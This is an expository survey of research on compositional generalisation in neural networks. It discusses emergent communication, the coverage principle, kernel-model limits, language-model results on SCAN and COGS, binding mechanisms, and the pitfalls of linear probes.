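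We could try to capture word order by treating each position in a command as a separate concept, but the theorem would then allow "jump" to have unrelated vectors as the first word and as the second. Soulos and colleagues left the same possibility open in their analysis of SCAN. Nesting is even harder to capture, because the theorem assumes a fixed number of concepts, while a phrase can contain other phrases to any depth.

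### Networks that communicate in tangled codes

Experiments on communication between networks seem to show that compositional codes are unnecessary. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) followed up Jacob Andreas's experiment, in which one network (the sender) describes objects to another (the receiver). Each object had two to four attributes. The networks developed their own language of short messages while training on 90% of the possible objects. When there were enough possible objects, the networks communicated almost perfectly about the other 10%.

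The researchers measured how compositional each language was in three ways. One of them, positional disentanglement, checks whether each position in a message is about a single attribute. For a message of L symbols, it is

(1/L) Σ_j [I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j).

Here I(s_j; a₁) is the information the j-th symbol carries about the attribute it is most informative about, I(s_j; a₂) is the information it carries about the second most informed attribute, and H(s_j) is the symbol's entropy, a measure of how much it varies. A perfectly compositional language of this type scores 1.

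Compositionality and accuracy on new objects were significantly correlated in only 4 of 141 experimental settings. Most settings had no more than ten runs, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But some individual languages clearly generalised without being compositional. In one setting, languages with over 98% accuracy on new objects had positional disentanglement scores as low as 0.02.

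Chaabouni and colleagues examined one language with a fairly high score of 0.70 and over 99% accuracy. It used three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes. The researchers shuffled some of the symbols between messages to find out what the others contributed.

| Symbols left in place | First attribute correct | Second attribute correct |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1% | 3% |
| Second only | 1% | 68% |
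| Third only | 89% | 1% |
| Second and third | 89% | 69% |
| First and third | 100% | 3% |
| First and second | 1% | 100% |

The third symbol mostly conveys the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly conveys the second attribute. The first symbol conveys almost nothing on its own, but it resolves the ambiguity that remains in the other two. Its meaning depends on the symbols around it, so the code is not made up of separate parts that keep their meaning across contexts.

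Chaabouni and colleagues did find advantages in compositional languages. Of the languages that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, 90% reached more than 80% accuracy on new objects, and new receivers learned the more compositional languages faster. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, however, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) wrote languages by hand and found that, depending on the task, a non-compositional language could support generalisation as well as a compositional one, or better.

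### A harder test for the same networks

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, replied that testing on a random 10% of objects is too easy. They gave the networks objects with two attributes, each with 100 possible values, but included the value 0 in only three training examples: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test contained all the other pairs with a 0, which makes it similar to SCAN's add-jump split.

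The original networks got 91% of the ordinary held-out objects right but none of the hard ones. Networks with a modified attention mechanism, adapted from designs that had done well on SCAN, got 98% of the ordinary objects and 42% of the hard ones right. No run with a low score for either positional disentanglement or topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages, succeeded on the hard test. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation.

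"Necessary" is a strong conclusion from 40 runs, 20 for each design. Only the design with attention ever succeeded, and it also tended to produce more compositional messages. The attention mechanism could have caused both the successes and the more compositional messages. The experiment shows that the earlier results depended on an easy test. It also shows that regular messages are not enough for success on the hard test, because a receiver of the original design averaged only 44% on it after training on perfectly regular messages written by hand.

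Another reply is that the usual measures miss some compositional languages. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that the large amount of variation in these languages hides their regularity. Human languages also have variation, such as synonyms, and are still compositional. In the paper's experiments, more regular languages generalised better early in training, but the correlation disappeared once the languages were regular enough to generalise reliably. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of the field, also concludes that when researchers account for variation, they find that compositional structure reliably emerges and helps generalisation.

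This reply may explain many of the low scores, but it is less convincing for the language in the table, where the first symbol clearly helps convey both attributes. That language generalises even though its code is partly tangled.

This does not contradict the theorem, though, because the theorem is about the embedding just before a linear readout, not the messages passed between the two networks. In these experiments, that embedding is the receiver's final hidden state, which could have separate components for the two attributes even if the message did not.

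### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Evidence from hidden activity is more direct. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied how transformers generalise when they can learn only from which parts of the input behave alike. They proposed a principle that gave the first version of the paper its title, *The Coverage Principle* (2025).

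Suppose each input has three symbols. One function turns the first two symbols into an intermediate value, and another combines that value with the third symbol to give the answer. If "A B" and "C D" have the same intermediate value, they lead to the same answer whenever the same third symbol follows. A learner that picks up this pattern in training can treat the two pairs as interchangeable. If it has seen the answer to "A B F", it can then answer "C D F" correctly even though "C D F" was not in its training data.

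A training set's coverage is the set of all inputs that a learner can reach from the training examples by chains of such swaps. According to the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on swaps cannot generalise reliably beyond this set. Chang and colleagues use k for the number of shared contexts in which two fragments must have given the same answer before a learner swaps them.

Transformers trained on tasks with 50 symbols and two functions chosen at random stayed at chance accuracy, about 2%, outside the coverage. No learner could have done better than chance, because these questions required an entry of a random table that had never appeared in training.

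With 5,000 training examples, every new combination of familiar function entries was inside the coverage, with at least one shared context to support it, but one such context was not enough in practice. Even with 10,000 examples, the network learned combinations with more supporting contexts much faster and more reliably. With about 20,000 examples, accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The network's hidden activity followed the same pattern. Fragments with the same intermediate value had similar vectors, and the more evidence training had provided that they were interchangeable, the more similar the vectors were. Causal interventions showed that these groups of vectors affected the answers. So a network that generalises by swapping can still develop a reusable code for an intermediate value, but only for fragments that training provides enough evidence are interchangeable.

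Chang and colleagues proved that, for a learner restricted to swaps, the number of training examples needed grows roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where n is the number of symbols. In their experiments, the exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required almost five times as many examples. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change this growth rate.

Their most relevant result on necessity comes from a variant of the task in which the second symbol affected the second function directly, as well as contributing to the intermediate value. Two fragments with the same intermediate value were then interchangeable only if they also shared the second symbol. After 36,000 passes through the training data, a transformer got 96% of new combinations right, but it represented the same intermediate value differently depending on the second symbol.

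This network succeeded on unseen combinations using codes that changed from one context to another. Its training set contained about four fifths of all combinations of familiar entries, so the test was much easier than SCAN's add-jump split. Still, the result is a counterexample to the general claim that success requires a code that keeps its meaning across contexts.

The coverage principle may also explain why the add-jump split is hard. In training, "jump" and "run" appear in the same context only when each stands alone, and there they have different answers. A network therefore can't get from "run twice" to "jump twice" by swapping fragments that have identical answers. To answer correctly, it has to recognise that "jump" relates to JUMP as "run" relates to RUN.

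Chang and colleagues point out that their random functions deliberately exclude other ways to generalise that real tasks offer, such as using the same operation at two different steps. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds that coverage concerns new data within a fixed task, while a network may also have to carry out new arrangements of operations.

### When separate parts are enough

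Even if success does not require a compositional representation, having one nearly guarantees success at the simple task of naming the parts. In the two-valued setting of the 2026 theorem, sums of concept vectors with orthogonal differences are sufficient as well as necessary for success. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves a similar result for two concepts with many values. If the embeddings are sums of concept vectors, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to learn all the other combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, a learner would need only 20 of the 100 combinations.

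Such embeddings are difficult to obtain. When the researchers trained image networks from scratch, the networks developed them only if the training data included many different values and combinations. Adding more images of the same combinations did not help.

Most tasks require more than naming the parts. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) studied what a learner can compute from a compositional representation it is given. They used kernel models, which keep their representation fixed and learn only a readout. Such a model computes its output for a new input by adding up the input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

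They proved that these models can only add. For a training input with parts z₁ and z₂, the answer has the form

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂),

where the last term belongs to that particular pair. For a pair that never appeared in training, the last term is missing and only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) remains.

This is enough for a task in which each symbol stands for a number and the answer is the sum. But the model still gets the sums wrong, because it stores part of each training answer in the term for the specific pair, and that part does not carry over to new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In a large class of these tasks, the model's answer is the true sum multiplied by

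m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is the number of values that training combines with every other value. S measures how strongly the representation encodes single parts, and has a maximum of 0.5 when it does not encode pairs at all. If p = 1 and S = 0.4, then m is two thirds, and the model's answer to 3 + 1 is about 2.7. With p = 4, it would be about 3.6.

Some tasks are impossible for these models, however much they train. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to judge whether two items belong together. People can work out that A goes with C from learning that A goes with B and B with C. Suppose the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new, and a positive score means "same group". The first two pairs should have positive scores and the last two negative ones. But the scores of the first two add up to

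f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F),

and the scores of the last two add up to exactly the same total. A total cannot be both positive and negative, so the model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. It has a perfectly regular code for every item, but lacks an operation that can compare them.

Deep networks can change their representations during training, so they may escape this limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, but only on tasks that can be solved by adding. On the addition task, with pictures of digits or objects instead of symbols, these networks also underestimated the new sums, and larger training sets reduced the error. In another task, one part of the input determined which of the other two parts mattered. When a large group of combinations was left out of training, that part alone predicted the answer in two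 thirds of the remaining examples, and the networks did worse than chance on the omitted combinations. They had learned which answers were likely in training, as the task-distribution explanation predicts.

### Having the parts and using them

A network may also fail to use parts that researchers can decode from its activity, as in the 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues that Vegner and colleagues cite.

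Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied the relation between decoding and success more systematically. They built each task by adding together a few modules from a larger set to make a small network. They then trained ordinary feedforward networks to imitate these small networks, given an input and a description of the task, and tested them on combinations of modules not seen in training.

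Larger networks and more training tasks both improved accuracy, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Size alone was not enough, because the networks did poorly if a module never appeared in training or if one group of modules never appeared together with the rest.

The table shows results for tasks made from three of 16 modules. Each figure is an R² score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

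| Task description | Modules decoded from the description | Modules decoded from hidden activity | Performance on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of modules | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, a linear probe could decode the modules from the network's hidden activity but not from the worked examples, so the network had identified the parts of the task and represented them in a simple form. Across networks of different sizes, those whose modules were easier to decode also did better on new tasks. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in four image generators, which were better at producing unusual combinations, such as a panda with melons for eyes, when a probe could identify the separate elements.

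Some of the networks that failed had received the list of modules directly as input, but this information had disappeared from their deeper layers. Listing the parts separately in the input therefore does not ensure that a network will retain them, let alone use them.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that if a network gets nearly all tasks right, and the tasks are different enough, some decoder can recover the modules from the task description. The theorem would also hold for a network that stored every task separately, so it doesn't establish that the representation is compositional. This is because the decoder can be as complicated as necessary. For example, it could compare the network's answers with those of every possible task and look up the modules of the best match. The evidence for separate parts comes from the experiments, where a simple linear probe was enough to find them.

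## Do the scores of large language models settle the question?

Most of the networks described so far learned a single kind of task from data that researchers had chosen. A large language model first learns from a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and may then be trained further on particular tasks. Language models do far better on many of these benchmarks than the networks of 2018, and the strongest current ones solve problems much harder than translating navigation commands. Their scores are more difficult to explain, though, because the "new" combinations may have appeared in the pretraining text, and a model may work out its answer in writing instead of in its hidden activity.

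### Pretraining, prompting and rewards

Pretraining helps a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the pretrained model T5 scored 82.9% on COGS's generalisation test, while a transformer and an LSTM trained only on the benchmark scored 56.1% and 21.3%. On SCAN's length split, however, T5 scored 14.1%, slightly below the LSTM's 15.3%.

In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a model first lists the shorter commands inside a command and then translates them in turn, with the earlier translations in its prompt. Given 14 worked examples, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reached at least 99% on every SCAN split, including the length split. GPT-4 scored 58% in 2023 on the invented-word task that Lake and Baroni had given to people, but that result is now out of date.

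Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on the benchmark itself, still leaves the length split mostly unsolved. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu compared two kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). The first trains the model to imitate the correct answer one token at a time. The second, reinforcement learning, has the model write eight answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. The table gives results for the simplest reward, which is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for any other.

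| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, rewards | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, three splits with maximum compound divergence | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

These are small models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Their scores of around 80% on CFQ are still far above the 15% to 19% of 2019. Scores on the length split have barely changed since Lake and Baroni's best network got 20.8% in 2018.

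Rewards seem to have helped mainly by changing which answer the model gives first. In a separate test on the length split, Fu and Liu let Llama try each question ten times. After imitation training, its first answer was right 11.0% of the time, and at least one of the ten was right 23.8% of the time. After training with rewards, the first figure was 18.6% and the second was still 23.8%. The model could already produce most of these correct answers but had ranked them too low.

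The errors point towards the task-distribution explanation. On CFQ and on GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography, the wrong answers of models trained by imitation contained more three-symbol sequences that were common in the training data. Training with rewards weakened this tendency but did not remove it.

An average score can also hide a task on which models fail completely. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compare a part of COGS on which models generally succeed with one on which no model of the time made any progress. They argue that the contrast reflects deep differences between the tasks themselves.

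### How much is new to a pretrained model?

Vegner and colleagues argue that judging whether a model recombines parts systematically requires knowing the contexts in which those parts appeared in training. The add-jump split keeps "jump twice" out of SCAN's training data, but a language model may already have seen the phrase on web pages. If a company doesn't publish its training data, outsiders can't check which test phrases were new to the model.

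Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky measured the effect of this exposure in 2022. COGS shows some words, such as "hedgehog", in only one role in training and then tests them in another. The researchers replaced these words with invented strings like "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. In a second version, they used new symbols, whose vectors had not been trained during T5's pretraining.

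| Test words | Whole generalisation test | Word in a new role | Word in its training role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New symbols, random starting vectors | 32% | 37% | 79% |

Kim and her colleagues concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. However, the last column shows that T5 did no better with an invented string such as "bahufowu" when it kept its role from training, where the sentence requires no new combination of word and role. Much of the drop in performance therefore probably comes from the string being unfamiliar. The new symbols give clearer evidence of a failure to recombine, because T5 did fairly well with them in their old role and badly in a new one.

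Even that failure may have a narrow cause. With new symbols, a smaller T5 scored 28% on the whole test after full pretraining and 75% with no pretraining. Pretraining adjusts a network to a fixed set of word vectors, so the network may handle an arbitrary new vector badly. The low score would then be little evidence of how the network treats ordinary words.

Sun and colleagues later extended the experiment to GeoQuery and to SCAN's "turn left" split. Pretrained models again lost much of their accuracy when invented words replaced real ones, but models trained from scratch did not. Replacing the words also changed how the models ranked, and on the "turn left" split the rank correlation between the original and altered tests was below 0.3.

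*COGS* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that all three networks it tested scored significantly higher on new uses of words when each of those words had 100 training examples instead of one. Their scores on new sentence structures did not improve significantly. Pretraining may give a large language model many more than 100 examples of each word.

But exposure to the test words can't be the whole explanation. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Such models would have seen few English sentences containing the test words. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered the scores, so the pretraining material has to resemble the task in some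 way. Models might learn a general way of handling structured sequences from pretraining, which is compatible with either explanation of a high score.

Researchers have since tried invented words on models that learn from the prompt. *DecompSR* (2025) describes a test of spatial reasoning in English and in a nonsense vocabulary. The prompt paired nonsense stories with English equivalents but never translated individual words. On one-step questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% in English to 37% in the nonsense vocabulary, and that of o4-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, fell from 99% to 51%. On two-step questions, GPT-4o fell from 60% to 14% and o4-mini from 83% to 38%. Accuracy had already dropped sharply on one-step questions, which don't require combining steps, so much of the difficulty lay in learning the vocabulary.

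Newer models can at least classify invented words. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash put made-up adjectives and verbs into the right grammatical or semantic class 95% to 100% of the time, with 20 words in each class. This corresponds to working out that "jump" is a verb, but the add-jump test also requires the learner to use the verb in longer commands, which classification does not measure.

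The same problem affects models that match images with captions. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues built a synthetic test in which they knew which pairings the model had seen. Accuracy fell steadily as the pairings became less familiar. For three existing benchmarks, they estimated familiarity from the overlap with COCO, a public collection of captioned images. This estimate is useful when the model's training data are unavailable, but it can't establish that a pairing never occurred in them.

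### When the working is on the page

Suppose a model has to translate "jump around left twice after walk". It can write down the translation of "jump around left", copy it twice, and put WALK in front. Each partial result it writes becomes part of its input, and each remaining step is short and familiar.

Writing out intermediate steps could let a network succeed where it had failed, without any change to the network or its representations. The transformer trained with MLC, for instance, could nearly always answer the two parts of a question separately but never the whole. If it had been able to write down the result of the inner part and read it back, each step would have been a question it could already answer, and its score would have risen to nearly 99%.

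The same contrast appears on SCAN's length split, where code-davinci-002 got at least 99% right with written steps, while fine-tuned models that answer directly get about a fifth right. The written steps have separate parts that a reader can inspect and change. But the representation explanation is about a network's internal code, and here much of the structure is in the text.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on questions that need two steps, such as finding a book's author and then that author's year of birth. On four such tasks, GPT-4o failed 49% of the combined questions for which it had answered both steps correctly, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, failed 18%. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed 31%, compared with 41% for its ordinary model. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that the OpenAI models may differ in other ways, so written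 reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them.

They then examined the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 when it had to answer immediately. They converted the hidden activity at each layer into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared partway through the layers. For "bogus", for example, "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear, even though the final answer was correct.

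Whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to a task's accuracy (r² = 0.22). It was much more strongly related to whether a single shift in the space of word vectors led from the question to the answer (r² = 0.65). A model can therefore get a two-step question right with or without a detectable first step. The experiment shows two mechanisms behind correct answers, but it doesn't test new combinations, because Khandelwal and Pavlick did not keep the combinations they used out of pretraining. A film and its director's birth year, for example, may well occur in the same article.

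Some recent systems do the combining outside the network. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and determines what each call to it contains. In one design, the Recursive Language Model, the full input is stored separately. The model writes a program that sends short pieces of the input to further language model calls and combines the replies.

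Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With their harness, the model's scores on the long versions closely followed its scores in training. Without a harness, it often scored higher in training but improved less on the long versions. They attribute this to "locally in-distribution" inputs, their term for giving the model the kind of input it handles well in each call, even if the whole task is new. The complete system generalises to new tasks, but the harness, a program that anyone can read, does much of the combining. The results therefore don't show how the network represents a command in a single pass.

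Written reasoning doesn't always help a model use what it has learned from a prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could learn an arrangement of symbols from the prompt and then apply it in a new task. The reasoning models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some had partial success when the symbols lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed when the symbols lay in a grid.

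### Tags that tie words together

To answer questions about a short passage, a language model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B short passages that placed, for example, Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. They then asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model adds the same abstract tag to "Alice" and "France" and a different one to "Bob" and "Thailand". In their notation, the activity for attribute a with tag k is

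Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where f_A(a) represents the attribute and b_A(k) is the vector for the tag. People have a similar formula of their own.

If this is right, swapping the two countries' tags should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. To swap them, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many passages, then added it to one country's activity and subtracted it from the other's.

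| Change to the activity | Alice question correct | Bob question correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors added to both | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is especially informative because two exchanges should cancel out, and they did. Here a component can be changed separately, and changing it has the predicted effect, as the representation explanation requires.

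The experiment tested new combinations in the sense that it paired names with countries arbitrarily, so the model could not have relied on stored facts about where Alice lives. But the names and countries kept their usual roles in a simple sentence, which requires only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

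Later experiments connect the tags with order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a part of the model's activity that encodes the order of items, and shows that changing that part makes the model give an entity a different attribute. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that this works well for short lists and poorly for long ones. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of facts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie".

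Suppose the second clause of a passage says that Ann loves pie. To answer "Who loves pie?", a language model could look up the name in the second clause, look up the name attached to "pie", or follow a pointer directly to "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activity between pairs of passages designed so that each method would give a different answer. With 20 clauses, looking up the name by clause position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the intended one. A model combining all three methods matched the language models' predictions with 95% agreement.

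The pairings were again arbitrary, and the method also worked on much longer passages with other text between the facts. The results are evidence that the models use reusable codes for who goes with what, though the positional code becomes less precise as the list grows, unlike an exact symbolic address.

### Rules over arbitrary words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 continues patterns. Each prompt contained two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and an unfinished third. The researchers drew the words at random from the model's vocabulary, and the model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

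They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in the early layers mark the last word of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict whether the missing word is an A or a B. Heads in the late layers then retrieve the word itself.

The researchers tested the first two groups of heads with pairs of prompts that had the same last word in each example but followed different rules. Copying the activity of these heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule. When the researchers switched off the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all of them were off.

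This is good evidence for an operation that applies to arbitrary words, and because the words were random, the model is very unlikely to have seen the same triples before. But the rules were simple and surely familiar, and the test never required the model to apply one rule to the result of another. The early and middle heads also retained some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as an approximate form of symbol processing.

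The middle group was largely the same heads that produce function vectors (r = 0.82 between the two measures). Eric Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2023. They took a vector from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and added it to the activity for an unrelated prompt, which made the model carry out the task there. The vector therefore carries an operation into a new context. They also added vectors for different tasks together, and the sum made the model perform the combined task only in some cases. This second experiment is closer to a test of new combinations of operations, but its mixed result is consistent with both explanations.

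### Equal scores, different mechanisms

Researchers can't vary the data a pretrained model was trained on to see whether its mechanism changes. Li and Webb (2026) varied the training data in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training networks the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two words of the next.

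In some training sets, any word could be an A or a B, while in others a share of the words always played the same role. If every word has a fixed role, the network can identify the rule from the third word alone. When that word is one that is always an A, the rule is ABA, and the network doesn't have to compare it with the first word.

To test which networks represented the roles abstractly, Li and Webb took the average activity at the third word for each rule. They subtracted one average from a network's activity, added the other, and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other rule would give. This flip rate was 98% when no words had fixed roles and near zero when all of them did. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind as the training data was close to perfect in both cases.

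A low flip rate shows only that this particular code does not control the answer. The network might still have a general rule in some other form, so Li and Webb also reversed the roles, using words as B that had always been A. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words and fixed roles failed this test, but those with larger vocabularies passed it regardless of how many roles were fixed, so variety in the data could make up for the bias.

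Training on more rules also raised the flip rate. With 100 words, it was 5% for networks trained on two rules and 95% for networks trained on ten. The transformer design mattered much less. A simple feedforward network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, although it needed about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy.

Li and Webb found a similar dependence in a task like the one about Alice and Bob, where fixing the words' roles lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%. Their networks were small and their tasks narrow, so large models may develop differently. Large models may also change how they solve a task after their scores have stopped changing. Li and Webb's networks with the smallest vocabularies first solved the pattern task with almost no sign of abstract roles, and their flip rates rose sharply only after much more training.

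## Which tests could separate the two explanations?

Networks with the same score can work in different ways, as Li and Webb found with their small pattern-completing networks, so another benchmark of the usual kind won't separate the two explanations. Some researchers think well-chosen behavioural tests can show whether a network is compositional, while others think the question is about what happens inside it.

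### What counts as evidence

Russin and colleagues argue that behaviour can test the first half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, the prediction that networks without symbolic structure will fail to recombine familiar parts. Researchers can give networks tasks that require such recombination, and Russin and colleagues think that recent networks have plausibly passed. Only the second half, the claim that a successful network merely implements a symbolic system, requires examining the network's internals.

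Linguists inferred that people have grammars in much the same way, from the sentences speakers could understand, including sentences they had never heard before. They did not find these grammars by examining brains, so a stricter standard for networks would need some justification.

Russin and colleagues, though, treat compositional behaviour as evidence of a symbolic architecture rather than proof of one, as a symptom is evidence of a disease. They reject the view that having a symbolic architecture just means behaving compositionally, because calling a network "symbolic" would then only redescribe its behaviour.

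Vegner and colleagues answer that a test score is only a proxy for the ability being tested. For example, a psychologist who measures memory by asking people to recall a list learns about memory only as far as the task depends on it. A test that requires exactly the intended ability is very hard to build. Someone who understood a network's representations could also predict how it would perform on other tasks that need the same ability, even if all the available tests were flawed.

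Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why all minds are systematic. If nothing in a network's design or training guarantees systematicity, a perfect score leaves that question open. Even a full description of one network would then seem incomplete, because the next network trained in the same way might turn out differently. Russin and colleagues cite Robert Hadley's objection that a strict guarantee is too much to ask even of a symbolic system.

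Much of this disagreement is about which question to ask. Behaviour can show that a network does something critics said it could not do, but explaining how it does it requires looking at its internals. Finding out whether a training method reliably produces systematic networks requires comparing many networks. Both explanations of a high score are about how a network works, so behaviour alone cannot confirm either. It can still count heavily against one of them, and Goodale and Mascarenhas's own evidence against MLC was entirely behavioural.

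### Three levels of evidence

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm and colleagues sort the possible evidence into three levels. Level 1 is accuracy on test questions generated by the same procedure as the training questions. Level 2 is accuracy when researchers change the task's structure in a controlled way, for example by moving a function word or nesting one familiar rule inside another. Level 3 is an explicit grammar that researchers recover from the network's internal activity and that accounts for its answers.

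If the questions are new, a high Level 1 score can refute the idea that the network memorised whole questions. It also supports the claim that the network can use new symbols in familiar structures, but both explanations allow for that ability.

Failure at Level 2 can refute more. If a network stops applying a rule when the question stays within the trained range and only its structure changes, it does not apply that rule systematically, whatever its internal codes are. Willkomm and colleagues therefore think their behavioural results are enough to reject the claim that MLC, as currently trained, meets the 1988 challenge. The results can't show that the network has no reusable codes, because a later stage of the network may fail to use them. Success at Level 2 supports the view that the network has inferred the rule, but another mechanism could produce the same answers over the range tested.

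What researchers change at Level 2 also matters. Failures to combine two familiar rules concern systematicity, which Lake and Baroni had claimed, whereas failures on longer answers concern productivity, the ability to keep building larger expressions, which they had set aside. Averaging over both kinds of question would hide this difference.

Level 3 could support the representation explanation directly. For the word "twice", researchers would have to find internal states that encode the rule ⟦x twice⟧ → ⟦x⟧⟦x⟧ and show that these states explain the network's answers to commands containing "twice". If they found a collection of special-case methods instead, the representation explanation would be refuted for this word. Finding nothing would refute neither explanation, because the search might have missed the relevant internal states.

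The network's behaviour limits what researchers could find at Level 3. In the two-rule test, the MLC transformer answered both parts of a question correctly but got the whole question wrong, and no grammar that fits the examples produces that set of answers. At best, researchers could recover a grammar and an account of where the network stops following it.

### What a probe can miss

Probes are the easiest way to look for a part inside a network, but they may find information that the network never uses. Vegner and colleagues cite evidence that probes can recover properties irrelevant to success on the task, even when those properties are distributed in the data as random noise.

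A probe can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, demonstrated this using the two coordinates of points on a square. They gave networks 256 random cosine functions of the coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. They then tried to recover the coordinates with linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of a network's activity. The probes were almost perfect even on untrained networks, provided the networks had at least about 100 hidden units. With enough random features, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth property of the input.

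A probe for "jump" should therefore have an untrained network of the same size as a baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further checks. The first reverses the direction of prediction and asks how much of the network's activity the properties explain:

R²_rev = V_p / (V_p + V_r),

where V_p is the variance in activity that follows the properties linearly and V_r is all the remaining variance. If V_p is 1 and V_r is 4, the score is only 0.2, although a probe may still read the properties perfectly. In networks with 1,024 hidden units, the score was about 0.2 without training and 0.78 after training. It was 0.99 when training also included weight decay, a penalty on large connection strengths. An ordinary probe was close to perfect in all three cases.

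The second check is whether the properties determine the directions in which the network's activity varies most. The third is whether a probe trained under one condition still works under another, such as a different style of drawing. Kutluozen and colleagues applied their checks to six pretrained image models and found more structure in them than in a random network, but much less than in one whose activity mostly follows the chosen properties.

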